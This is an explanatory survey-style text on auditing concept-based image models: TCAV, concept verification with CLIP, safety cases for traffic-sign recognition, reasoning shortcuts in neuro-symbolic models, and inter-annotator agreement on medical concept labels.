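An auditor can check whether a property follows from this formula before anyone uses the model. "Melanoma → network" follows because both rules require the network. Debot and colleagues used this kind of check to verify that their CelebA model never predicts wavy hair for a face it has scored as bald, because every rule that could lead to "wavy hair" contained "not bald". On the digit pairs, they verified that no rule required two different digits in the same image.

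The reverse property, "network → melanoma", doesn't follow. If a lesion has an atypical network and regular streaks, the prediction depends on which rule the selector picks, and the selector is an ordinary neural network that the formula doesn't constrain. This limits what one can verify in any such model. For the seven-point checklist, one can verify that every lesion classified as melanoma has at least three points by adding up the points each rule requires. But the claim that every lesion with three points is classified as melanoma would have to hold for whichever rule the selector picked. A lesion can reach three points with two major criteria or with three minor ones, and these share no criterion, so the only rule that would accept both is one with no conditions, which would classify every lesion as melanoma. CMR can therefore prove that a model's melanoma predictions meet the expert's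 standards, but not that the model predicts melanoma whenever the expert would.

The selector also sees the image directly, so it can act as a side channel. Debot and colleagues prove that CMR needs only three rules to be as flexible as an unrestricted network. One rule always answers yes, one requires every concept, and one forbids every concept. By choosing among these three, the selector can produce either answer for any concept scores, and the rules then don't explain the prediction. To discourage this, they add a training term that pulls each rule towards the concept values of the positive examples it applies to.

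On two tasks where the true rules were known, the digit pairs and telling odd from even digits in different colours, CMR recovered all the correct rules in every run, including the fact that colour is irrelevant. In another experiment, Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1. The decision tree's accuracy on the sums fell to 77.6%, but CMR still reached 94.7%, so some of the information about the missing digits must have come through the selector. This helps accuracy, but an auditor would want to know how often the choice of rule, rather than the concepts, determined the answer.

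### Nudging an ordinary network along a concept

Kim and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in a layer's activations, then use that direction to test whether an ordinary network's output depends on the concept. They call this testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

Let a(x) be the layer's activations for an image x, let v be the concept's direction, and let h_k be the rest of the network, which computes the score for class k from the activations. The question is whether that score rises if the activations move a tiny step along v. The directional derivative gives the answer:

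S(x) = ∇h_k(a(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h_k lists how fast the class score changes with each activation. In a layer with only two activations, a gradient of (2, −1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more of the concept would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of images labelled k for which S is positive:

TCAV = (class-k images with S(x) > 0) / (all class-k images)

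Even a random set of photographs produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues train the direction many times, typically 500, against different contrast images, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. Since the score counts only the sign of the concept's influence on each image, a weak influence on every image gives the same score as a strong one. TCAV can show that a network uses the veil as evidence for melanoma, but not that it gives the veil twice as much weight as irregular streaks.

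Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, suits this kind of test because doctors have published criteria for grading it from 0 to 4 according to six kinds of abnormality. Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that predicts the disease and reported that it gave useful insights where the network diverged from a domain expert's knowledge. Storås and Sundgaard (2024) made a fuller comparison in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*. They trained a grading network on about 42,000 photographs from four public datasets. For each abnormality, they used 45 photographs that showed it and 20 contrast sets of 45 that didn't. They then computed TCAV scores on 50 photographs per grade.

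At grade 1, the criteria allow only microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and microaneurysms were the most important concept. At grade 2, intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA) scored highest, although doctors associate them mainly with grade 3.

This apparent violation of the rule has at least two other possible explanations. First, TCAV examines one class score at a time, so more IRMA could raise the network's score for grade 2 but raise its score for grade 3 even more, which would still move the network towards the grade that doctors would give. Second, the direction might represent something other than IRMA, which only one dataset labelled, in 159 photographs. Kim and colleagues found unexpected content in a "CEO" direction that they built from photographs. When they used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs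 wear suits and ties. Repeating the training with new contrast images doesn't remove such an association, because the CEO photographs still contain the suits.

Storås and Sundgaard also trained a concept bottleneck model on the same six abnormalities, with logistic regression as its label predictor. For this model, interventions are more informative than the concept rankings. If f followed the grading criteria, replacing g's wrong concept values with the right ones should improve the grades. Doing this across the test set raised balanced accuracy, which gives each grade equal weight, only from 56.0% to 59.0%, and plain accuracy fell from 55.0% to 54.0%. Plain accuracy rose to 64.6% when they corrected the concepts only for photographs the model had misgraded, so correcting them across the whole test set made about as many right grades wrong as it fixed.

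One likely reason is that the grade depends on the amount of each abnormality as well as its type, but the six concepts record only whether each abnormality is present. No label predictor could follow the doctors' criteria from that information alone. Another possible reason is that Storås and Sundgaard represented "present" and "absent" by the 99th and 1st percentiles of g's scores, and f's training data may have included few cases with such extreme values in several concepts at once.

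### Proving a statement about a set of inputs

Debot and colleagues could prove things about CMR because they had designed it for that. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, tried to prove similar things about an existing image classifier. They introduced a language called Con_spec for writing the statements. Its basic building block is the strength predicate, which compares two concepts. "Wheels > ears" is true of an image if its score for wheels is higher than its score for ears. A typical specification is:

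truck predicted → wheels > ears

Comparing two scores avoids having to decide how high a score must be before wheels count as present.

The scores come from CLIP, a vision-language model that turns images and captions into vectors of 512 numbers and is trained so that a picture and its caption point in similar directions. For the concept "metallic", Mangal and colleagues averaged the vectors of dozens of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They then measured how closely an image's vector points in the same direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

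cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The classifier they tested, a ResNet18, has its own internal encoding e(x), where CLIP's directions mean nothing. They therefore fitted an affine map, a matrix M and a vector d, that brings the classifier's encoding of each training image as close as possible to CLIP's vector for the same image. The concept score of the classifier is then:

score(x) = cos(M e(x) + d, t)

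where t is the averaged caption vector. The map explained about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images. It sometimes failed badly, as with a photograph of a plane that CLIP recognised directly but took for a ship when it received the classifier's encoding through the map.

A concept bottleneck model computes the label from the concept scores, but here the classifier's last layer computes it from e(x) without using them. So even a proven specification establishes only that the prediction "truck" and a high wheels score occur together, and the classifier might still be recognising trucks from the road in the image.

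The specifications came from RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with 18 attributes that people labelled in each image. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall) and twelve irrelevant ones, which makes 6 × 12 = 72 expected comparisons. The ten classes have 522 in total. In a real application, experts would write these comparisons themselves.

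To validate the concept scores, Mangal and colleagues measured how often test images of each class satisfied the expected comparisons. For trucks, the rates were consistently high except in comparisons involving text, both for CLIP's own scores and for those obtained through the map. This is some evidence that the scores are sensible, but a badly mislabelled score could pass the same check. If the "wheels" score responded to vehicles in general, it would still exceed the "ears" score on nearly every truck. To notice the error, one would have to look at vehicles with hidden wheels, and RIVAL10's image-level labels could be used to find them.

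Proving a specification also requires saying which inputs it covers. Requiring it to hold for all possible images is too strict, because most arrays of pixels are meaningless noise and nobody has a complete mathematical description of the realistic ones. For the ResNet18, Mangal and colleagues took a group of images, found the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 numbers in their encodings, and used these limits to define a box. A solver then searched the box for a point that the classifier would call a truck even though ears scored higher than wheels. If no such point exists, the specification holds throughout the box. The search takes only seconds because the length of the image vector appears in both cosines and cancels, which leaves linear inequalities. The solver also found the largest margin by which the wrong concept could outscore the right one.

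They tested only comparisons that held for more than 95% of the training images, so these were the ones most likely to succeed.

| Model | Box | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP itself | Around the average truck or car, in three sizes | Counterexamples in every case, with larger violations in larger boxes |
| ResNet18 | All images classified as trucks, or as cars | For trucks, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding, and "wheels > coloured eyes" had a large violation |
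| ResNet18 | Only the correctly classified ones | Smaller violations for every specification |
| ResNet18 | 11 truck boxes and 10 car boxes, each for images with a similar pattern of active neurons | Smaller violations overall, with different specifications holding in different boxes |

In three of the smallest boxes, every specification held, but each of these boxes contained only a single input.

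A violation may occur at an encoding that no real image produces, so it doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is wrong. If two trucks have encodings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box around them also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which may not match any photograph. With 512 dimensions and at most a few thousand photographs per class, almost all of the box consists of such mixtures. A proof has to cover them too, which is more than necessary. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to these mixtures.

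### Counting on real photographs

A year later, in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) counted how many photographs satisfied each expected comparison instead of using proofs. The team largely overlapped with the earlier one and used the same classifier, dataset and kind of map. The classifier recognised 474 of 502 test photographs of trucks, and most of the 72 expected comparisons held for a large share of those 474. The exceptions were "metallic > tail" and comparisons involving text, such as "text > horns". CLIP's own scores also failed on comparisons involving text in the earlier work, so those failures are probably weak evidence about the classifier. The failure of "metallic > tail" could come from the classifier's encoding, the map, or how CLIP represents a tail.

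Hu and colleagues also devised a way to locate the source of a wrong label. They had CLIP classify each misclassified image twice, once from CLIP's own vector and once from the classifier's mapped encoding, and kept only the images that CLIP classified correctly from its own vector. If the mapped encoding led to the wrong class, they attributed the mistake to the encoder, the part of the network that produces e(x). If it led to the right class, the encoding was evidently good enough, so they attributed the mistake to the last layer. This roughly matches the distinction between an error in g and an error in f. Of the 145 mistakes they could analyse, 61 were encoder errors and 84 were last-layer errors.

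The comparisons fit this division. For 14 trucks with last-layer errors, only two of the 72 expected comparisons differed by more than 0.2 from the rates for correctly classified trucks. The model gave these trucks about the right concept scores but still mislabeled them. For the eight trucks with encoder errors, ten comparisons differed by 0.25 to 0.45, and eight of them involved wheels or text. With only eight photographs, though, a difference of 0.25 amounts to two photographs.

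Hu and colleagues tested the method by randomising some of the network's weights. When they randomised weights throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the last layer. When they randomised the last layer, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the last layer. But when they randomised just one block of the encoder, it attributed only 1,183 errors to the encoder and wrongly attributed 3,064 to the last layer. In that case, an auditor relying on the method would have looked for the fault in the label predictor instead of the encoder.

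Hu and colleagues also proposed a monitor that flags a prediction if the pattern of comparisons looks more like past mistakes than past successes. Its performance on ordinary mistakes is unclear because they report that it caught between 50% and 100% of them in each class but only 16.3% in total, and no average of the class figures could be that low.

### From a safety requirement to concepts

Carmakers need more than a single test to show that a system is acceptably safe. They have to present a safety case, which is a documented argument with evidence for each requirement. In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) developed part of a safety case for a car that hands control back to the driver when it detects a roadwork sign. They used a concept bottleneck model with hard concept scores, trained on 43 classes of German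 traffic signs.

Their top-level requirement is "Roadwork signs shall be detected." For an ordinary network, this becomes a minimum recall, the share of roadwork signs that the network finds, and a minimum precision, the share of its roadwork predictions that are right. The concepts allow a finer breakdown, because a roadwork sign has a definition:

roadwork ↔ white ∧ red border ∧ triangular ∧ construction-site symbol

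Costa de Araujo and colleagues therefore also require a minimum recall for each of the four concepts on roadwork signs. If the model misses a sign, an engineer can trace the failure to a particular concept. The best of their 50 trained models missed one roadwork sign. It identified the sign as white, triangular and red-bordered but missed the construction-site symbol, so it labelled the sign "yield". This traceability came with lower average accuracy, at 97.3% compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network.

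To see whether labels and concepts agreed, they sorted the test images into four groups:

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Label correct** | 12,288 | 57 |
| **Label wrong** | 0 | 285 |

The zero means that f never gave a wrong label when it received correct concepts. This is direct evidence that f follows the definitions, but it covers few distinct inputs despite the 12,288 images. All images of a sign class share the same concept labels, so images with fully correct concepts give f at most 43 different patterns, out of about nine trillion possible combinations of the 43 concepts. Correct concepts on another test set of the same signs would only repeat patterns that f has already labeled correctly.

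Costa de Araujo and colleagues find the 57 images in the top right more worrying because the model got the right label from wrong concepts. In one case, it correctly recognised the end of an 80 km/h limit but also predicted a red border that wasn't there. By the strict definition, f should have rejected that combination. On a more forgiving reading, the other concepts were enough to identify the sign, and it was reasonable for f to ignore one mistake. An engineer has to decide in advance which of these behaviours the rule requires.

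The safety case also includes rules to check while the car is driving. For example, the model must report exactly one main colour and one shape, and at most one border colour. These rules caught an error in which the model found no correct concepts for a priority-road sign and labelled it "no entry". They wouldn't have caught the missed roadwork sign, because white, triangular and red-bordered is a valid description of a yield sign. They also wouldn't have caught an ice warning that the model described as blue and round with an arrow, and labelled "keep right".

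Costa de Araujo and colleagues measure how severe a mistake is by counting the concepts the model got wrong. The ice warning had seven wrong concepts and the missed roadwork sign had only one, but it was the roadwork sign that should have made the car hand control to its driver. The count is therefore more useful for finding poor photographs than for ranking mistakes by danger.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that their concept predictor is still a black box and that correlated concepts make it hard to know whether it learned each one. If g recognised the roadwork sign as a whole and then reported the four concepts that go with it, it would still meet all four recall requirements, give f the correct pattern and pass the driving-time checks. An engineer could expose this by testing g on a photograph of a roadwork sign whose red border has faded to white, but only if the photograph's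 concept labels describe the faded sign rather than the sign's standard definition.

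## Can a model obey the rule while its concepts mean something else?

A traffic-sign model that recognises the whole sign can output the right concepts without detecting them. In a reasoning shortcut, by contrast, the model gets the rule and the labels right but the concepts wrong.

The risk of a model obeying the rule with unintended concepts is greatest when developers have no concept labels. They can fix the expert's rule as the label predictor, train the concept predictor on the final labels alone, and hope that the rule makes it learn the intended concepts. This avoids the work of labelling concepts. Researchers call such models neuro-symbolic because they combine a neural network with symbolic rules.

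### Two concepts are enough

Suppose a photograph can show concept a, concept b, both or neither. A model could label both concepts correctly, or it could swap them, negate one, or negate both. Two possible orders and two possible signs for each concept give eight one-to-one relabellings. The table shows what happens to the labels under two rules.

| What the model reports as "a, b" | Rule: exactly one is present | Rule: at least one is present |
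|---|---|---|
| a, b | labels correct | labels correct |
| b, a | labels correct | labels correct |
| not a, not b | labels correct | some labels wrong |
| not b, not a | labels correct | some labels wrong |
| the four versions with a single "not" | all labels wrong | some labels wrong |

Under "exactly one is present", four of the eight models have perfect accuracy, and three of those four have the wrong concepts. Under "at least one is present", two models have perfect accuracy, and one of them has the concepts swapped. More photographs wouldn't change these counts, since the comparison already covers all four combinations.

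A model can also merge combinations. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) work through the "exactly one" rule in full in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A model can report each of the four true combinations as any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. The labels stay correct as long as the two "yes" combinations are reported as "yes" combinations and the two "no" combinations as "no" combinations, which is true of 2² × 2² = 16 maps. One of these is the correct map, and the other 15 are shortcuts. In one shortcut, the model reports "b alone" whenever exactly one concept is present and "neither" otherwise. It then never reports concept a, and its value for concept b always matches the label.

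The "at least one" rule allows more shortcuts. Three combinations share the label "yes" and one has the label "no", so 3³ × 1 = 27 maps keep the labels correct, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

### Definition and count

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a concept predictor that fits the training labels as well as any predictor could, but whose concept probabilities differ from the true ones. Such a predictor is not undertrained, so training it for longer would not correct its concepts.

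They also give a way to count shortcuts. Let c be the true concept values of an input, α(c) the values that the model reports, and r the rule. Then:

number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[ r(α(c)) = r(c) for every c in the training data ] − 1

The sum runs over all maps α that the concept predictor could learn. The bracket equals 1 if α keeps every training label correct and 0 otherwise, and the final −1 removes the correct map from the count.

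The formula assumes that every image shows its concepts unambiguously and that the rule gives each combination of concepts exactly one label, which is always correct. It also counts only models that always predict the same concepts for the same true combination. Probabilistic mixtures of these models can fit the labels equally well, so if one shortcut exists, there can be infinitely many.

If M combinations of concepts share a label and the predictor can learn any map, those combinations multiply the number of maps that get every label right by M^M. The seven-point checklist labels 114 combinations melanoma and 14 benign. A model with the checklist built in, trained only on the checklist's labels, would therefore have 114¹¹⁴ × 14¹⁴ such maps, or about 3 × 10²⁵⁰. Most of these are absurd, and no network is likely to learn them. But 3! × 4! = 144 of them only exchange names among criteria that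 earn the same points. For example, a model that swaps the names "blue-white veil" and "atypical vessels" still gives every lesion the correct total.

According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), labels alone can determine what the concepts mean only if each label follows from a single combination of concept values. A yes-or-no diagnosis based on two or more yes-or-no concepts can't meet this condition, because there are at least four combinations and only two labels. Determining what those concepts mean therefore requires information besides the labels.

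Gaps in the training data can allow more shortcuts, because the formula only checks combinations that occur there. Developers can count the shortcuts before training a model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program that uses automated reasoning to find and count the shortcuts of a given task. A quicker check is to exchange two concept values. If every training label is still correct, the task has a shortcut. If no exchange keeps every label correct, the task may still have one, as Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview.

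The theory so far covers fairly simple rule languages. *Moose* (2026) notes that no published result dealt with OWL, a standard language for writing ontologies. This gap matters to anyone whose expert rules come from a large medical vocabulary.

### Pedestrians and red lights

The standard example comes from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images in which a model has to decide what a car may do. In a simplified version, the rule is:

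pedestrian ∨ red light → stop

A model could report "red light" whenever there is either a red light or a pedestrian. It would still obey the rule by stopping at the right times, but when it stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would be a red light that isn't there.

The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose engineers install the same concept predictor in an autonomous ambulance, with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance then drives on when there are people in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians wouldn't catch this, because the proof refers to the model's "pedestrian" score.

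This particular confusion is an illustration that Marconato and colleagues did not measure. In their 2023 experiments, they measured average performance on the full task, which has four possible actions and 21 concepts. They used DeepProbLog, which guarantees that every prediction obeys the rules by applying them as a fixed last layer. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 100.

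| Training | F1 on actions | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, plus a penalty that spreads predictions over more concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action labels and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept predictor trained on concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Anyone choosing among these models by action score would pick one of the first two, which score worst on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by three. For some actions, the model trained without concept labels predicted the same combination of concepts for every true combination, much like the merged maps in the two-concept example.

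Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole shortfall. Even with concept labels, the concepts reached an F1 of only about 60, and some of the labels were poor. In many images, annotators marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, and every version of the model learned to do the same. An F1 of 71.4 on the actions is also far from a perfect fit, so the strict definition applies only loosely here.

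### When the model also learns the rule

In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn f from data, as most concept bottleneck models do, but have only some concept labels or none.

Swaps and negations are therefore no longer errors in themselves. If g outputs "not a" for a, f can learn to negate it back, so all eight relabellings in the two-concept example can give perfect labels. Bortolotti and colleagues count these models as having the intended meanings, because each learned concept still corresponds to exactly one real concept and f applies the right rule once the concepts are translated. But the concepts no longer have names, and someone has to match them to human labels before interpreting f. Until then, a negative weight on "veil" could mean that the model treats a veil as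 evidence against melanoma, or that its "veil" concept is high when the veil is absent.

Learning the rule also allows many more errors, since a bad set of concepts can be combined with a bad rule that compensates for it. These pairs are called joint reasoning shortcuts. For the "exactly one" task, combining all 256 maps with all 16 possible rules on two concepts gives 4,096 pairs, of which 168 get every label right. Eight of those have the intended meanings, which leaves 160 joint shortcuts, compared with 15 when the rule is fixed. In a task with a handful of digits, where the label is whether the sum of two digits is odd, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when it is learned.

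Another test used a biased version of the odd-or-even task, in which the training pairs were two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can get all of these right by reducing each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtracting the second from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives −1, which matches no label. A bottleneck model trained without concept labels had an F1 of 99 on the kinds of pairs seen in training and 1 on pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one.

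Providing concept labels for every training image raised the second figure only to 40. It reached 97 when f was also trained directly on true concept values and their labels. So even a model with well-supervised concepts can learn a rule that fails on combinations of concept values absent from its training data. An auditor who finds that f departs from the expert's rule should check whether the training data included the combinations where the two differ.

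Concepts are identifiable if the data and the training method leave only one possible meaning for them, apart from harmless renaming. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the labels perfectly has concepts with the intended meanings. The proof needs the same assumptions as the counting formula and one more about f. When f receives a mixture of two combinations with different labels, it must not be more confident than it is for whichever of the two gives it higher confidence. Otherwise a model could do better by mixing combinations, and ruling out deterministic shortcuts would not rule out shortcuts that use such mixtures.

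This reduces the problem to a finite list, but the list is rarely empty. Adding two digits, each processed separately, has no joint shortcuts. On that task, a bottleneck model trained without concept labels reached an F1 of 98 on the sums and 99 on the digits. When the label was only whether the sum is odd, the same kind of model got 90 on the labels and 9 on the digits. DeepProbLog, which received the correct rule, got 99 on the labels and 43 on the digits.

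### What each remedy removes

The counting formula shows how differently the usual remedies work in the two-concept example. The counts below assume a fixed rule and training data that includes all four combinations.

| Remedy | Shortcuts left, "exactly one" | Shortcuts left, "at least one" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 26 |
| Correct labels for concept a only | 0 | 3 |
| Training on both rules at once | 3 | 3 |
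| Reconstruction of the input | 3 | 5 |
| Separate processing of a and b | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertainty estimates | 15 | 26 |

**Concept labels.** Under "exactly one", a and the label together determine b, so labelling one concept settles both. Under "at least one", the label is "yes" whenever a is present, so b could be present or absent. Labelling every concept in every combination leaves only the correct map. Bortolotti and colleagues call this the only general way to be sure of avoiding shortcuts, but it is expensive.

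A few labels may be enough if the network already encodes images of the same concept similarly. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses a single labelled image of each digit as a prototype. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) counts the shortcuts that remain with such prototypes, but assumes that the network's encodings separate the concepts cleanly. This assumption is more plausible for handwritten digits than for pigment networks in skin lesions.

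Training a model on several tasks whose rules use the same concepts leaves fewer ways for those concepts to be wrong. If the driving model had also trained on emergencies, where the car must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights, it would have had to recognise pedestrians correctly. Its red-light score could still be wrong whenever a pedestrian was present, because the car must stop for the pedestrian under either rule.

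In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested three systems on digits. These were DeepProbLog and two systems that add the rule as a training penalty, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. When they trained the systems to add a small selection of digit pairs, F1 on the digits was zero for all three. Training on multiplication alone gave an F1 between 38 and 78, and training on both tasks gave at least 98. This approach requires finding a second task that depends on the same concepts in a different way. In medicine, that task might be a second diagnosis with its own reliable labels.

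**Reconstruction** requires the model to also rebuild the image from its concepts and some extra variables for style, such as handwriting. A model that has merged two combinations can't rebuild both, so this requirement rules out merging. It doesn't rule out swaps, because the model can rebuild an image of b just as easily if it calls it "a". Reconstruction also relies on the style variables carrying no information about the concepts, and complex photographs are hard to rebuild.

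If the network processes each object separately, its prediction for one can't depend on another. Where this is possible, it is very effective at preventing shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained 30 well-fitting models per system on the parity of three bits, and all of them learned shortcuts. On sums of two digits, between 83% and 100% of models did. When the systems processed each bit or digit separately, no models learned shortcuts on either task.

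The parity result depends partly on the number of bits. If one network reads all three bits and reverses each of them, the parity changes and the labels are wrong. With two bits, reversing both leaves the label correct, and this is the only shortcut left in the table.

For tasks like adding digits, the concept error is bounded even when the model fits imperfectly. Marconato and colleagues report a result by Wang and co-workers for a single network that reads k objects in turn. If the rule gives a different label for each value that all k objects can share, the concept error is at most on the order of the label error to the power 1/k. With two digits and a label error of 1%, this bound is on the order of 10%, so accurate labels are weaker evidence of accurate concepts than they seem.

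Separate processing requires an input that can be split into parts. Developers can crop the digits out of a picture, but a veil and an irregular pigment network can occupy the same patch of skin. For a street scene, developers would first need a detector that finds pedestrians and traffic lights separately, and someone would have to label the images used to train it.

It also fails when the data has gaps. Marconato and colleagues trained on 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. Since 8 + 4 and 9 + 3 are both 12, a model can exchange even and odd digits and still get the sums right. All three systems processed the digits separately, yet their F1 on the digits was below 1 out of 100, while two of them scored above 98 on the sums. Reconstruction didn't help, as one would expect with an exchange. Concept labels alone raised one system's digit F1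 to 21.5 and left the others near zero. Combining the labels with the penalty that spreads predictions over more values raised the three systems to 88, 42 and 99. Evidently, even when a remedy rules out the shortcuts in theory, training can still fail to find the solution that remains.

Another approach leaves the shortcuts in place but tries to make the model's uncertainty estimates show users which concepts to distrust. A model that cannot distinguish pedestrians from red lights should give each a probability of one half and remain confident about green lights.

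Most neuro-symbolic models can't always be certain of a label while remaining uncertain about which concepts are present, because they predict each concept independently. Suppose the "exactly one" rule gives the label "yes", so that either a or b is present, and nothing indicates which. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, there is a 0.25 chance that both are present and a 0.25 chance that neither is, so the probability of "yes" is only 0.5. To be certain of the label, the model must set one concept to 1 and the other to 0, though it has no reason to prefer either choice. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) prove in general that independent predictions can't express uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts.

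*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training several concept predictors. Each must fit the labels, and a training term encourages their concept predictions to differ. If one predicts "a alone" and another predicts "b alone", their average gives each combination a probability of one half while the label stays certain. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) instead replaces the independent predictions with a single model that can represent dependencies between concepts. On BDD-OIA, this model's concept predictions were more accurate than DeepProbLog's, and its confidence matched its accuracy better.

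When the ensemble's predictors disagree about a concept, that is good evidence that the labels leave its meaning open. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels settle the meaning, because a few predictors can cover only a few shortcuts and may all have missed the relevant one. The ensemble is perhaps most useful for deciding what to spend an annotation budget on. Marconato and colleagues used its uncertainty to choose which concept labels to request from people.

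## How far do human annotators agree on concepts, and what do their errors do to a model?

Developers need human concept labels to rule out reasoning shortcuts, and auditors need them to check what a model's concepts mean. Both uses require correct labels. But experts don't always see the same concepts in the same image, and a model trained on one expert's labels also learns that expert's mistakes and habits.

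### How people label concepts

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) released 3,886 photographs of skin disease with labels for 48 concepts, such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer". Two dermatologists drew up the list, and one dermatologist with six years of experience then ticked the concepts present in each photograph. The labeller got no detailed definitions, since dermatologists learn these terms in training. The labeller could reject a poor photograph but could not mark an individual concept as "unsure". An empty box can therefore mean that the concept is absent, or that the photograph doesn't show enough to tell.

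Rückert, Bloch and colleagues (2024) gave their annotators more options in *ROCOv2*, a collection of 79,789 radiology images from published articles. Each image is labelled with the type of scan, and most X-rays also with the body region and the direction of the beam. People labelled part of the collection from scratch, models trained on those labels sorted the rest, and people then corrected the models' mistakes. Annotators followed written guidelines and could consult the caption and the article. They could choose "unknown" if they were still uncertain, or "other" if an image fitted none of the categories or several at once. Keeping these answers separate helps distinguish problems with the list of categories, suggested by many "other" answers, from problems with the images, suggested by many "unknown" answers.

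Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, gave annotators suggested labels for every image in their dataset, REVEAL-CXR. Language models read the original radiology reports and proposed the labels from a list of 12 findings. Seventeen chest radiologists then reviewed 1,000 of the X-rays, with three radiologists per X-ray, without seeing the reports or one another's answers. They could choose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree", and add a comment. They used "agree mostly" so inconsistently that Wei and colleagues counted it as disagreement.

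Suggested labels save time and draw attention to findings a radiologist might miss, but they can also influence the radiologist's answers. For 619 of the 1,000 X-rays, the majority of these radiologists objected to the suggested list, so they weren't simply accepting what they were shown. Still, a doubtful finding stays on the list unless someone objects to it.

Daneshjou and colleagues checked their labels in two ways. One dermatologist reviewed the existing labels for 323 photographs and agreed with 97.6% of them. Two others labelled 956 photographs from scratch, and their labels matched the existing ones 94% of the time. The figures aren't quite comparable, because a reviewer who sees only the concepts already marked as present can reject wrong ones but isn't prompted to add missing ones.

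Studies that have several people label each case need a way to settle disagreements. Wei and colleagues took the majority view, while Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, relied on a senior specialist. Two oncologists independently answered the same 500 questions about the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and agreed on 326. A senior haematologist reviewed the other 174, of which the final set kept 143 and left out 31. The protocol would work equally well for images.

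### Correcting for chance

Raw percentages of agreement are misleading for rare concepts, because two people who seldom tick a box will agree on nearly all the empty ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator ticked the box at random but just as often. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect.

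Suppose two dermatologists look for a blue-white veil in 100 photographs:

| | B: present | B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: present** | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **A: absent** | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| **Total** | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 88 = 92 photographs. Each marks the veil in 8% of them, so random ticking would give

p_e = 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.853

κ = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.46

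Kappa is only moderate because the dermatologists agreed on just four of the 12 photographs in which at least one of them saw a veil. The same 92% agreement would be much better evidence if the concept were common. If both dermatologists had marked 46 photographs, neither had marked another 46, and each alone had marked four, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

SkinCon resembles the rare-veil example. A photograph has on average about three of the 48 concepts, so someone who left every box empty would match the released labels on about 45 boxes, or 94%. The independent dermatologists also reached 94%. Daneshjou and colleagues don't give a kappa or say what the 94% is a percentage of. If they counted every box, chance agreement would be about 88% and kappa about 0.49. The dermatologists would then have disagreed on roughly three boxes per photograph, about the same as the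 number of concepts present. If they counted only the ticked concepts, 94% would be excellent.

A single agreement figure for all 48 concepts would be of limited use. SkinCon's larger subset has 2,139 photographs with erythema, or redness, but only five with a blue colour. Someone testing a rule about blue lesions needs to know how well dermatologists agree on which lesions are blue, and five photographs are too few to measure that.

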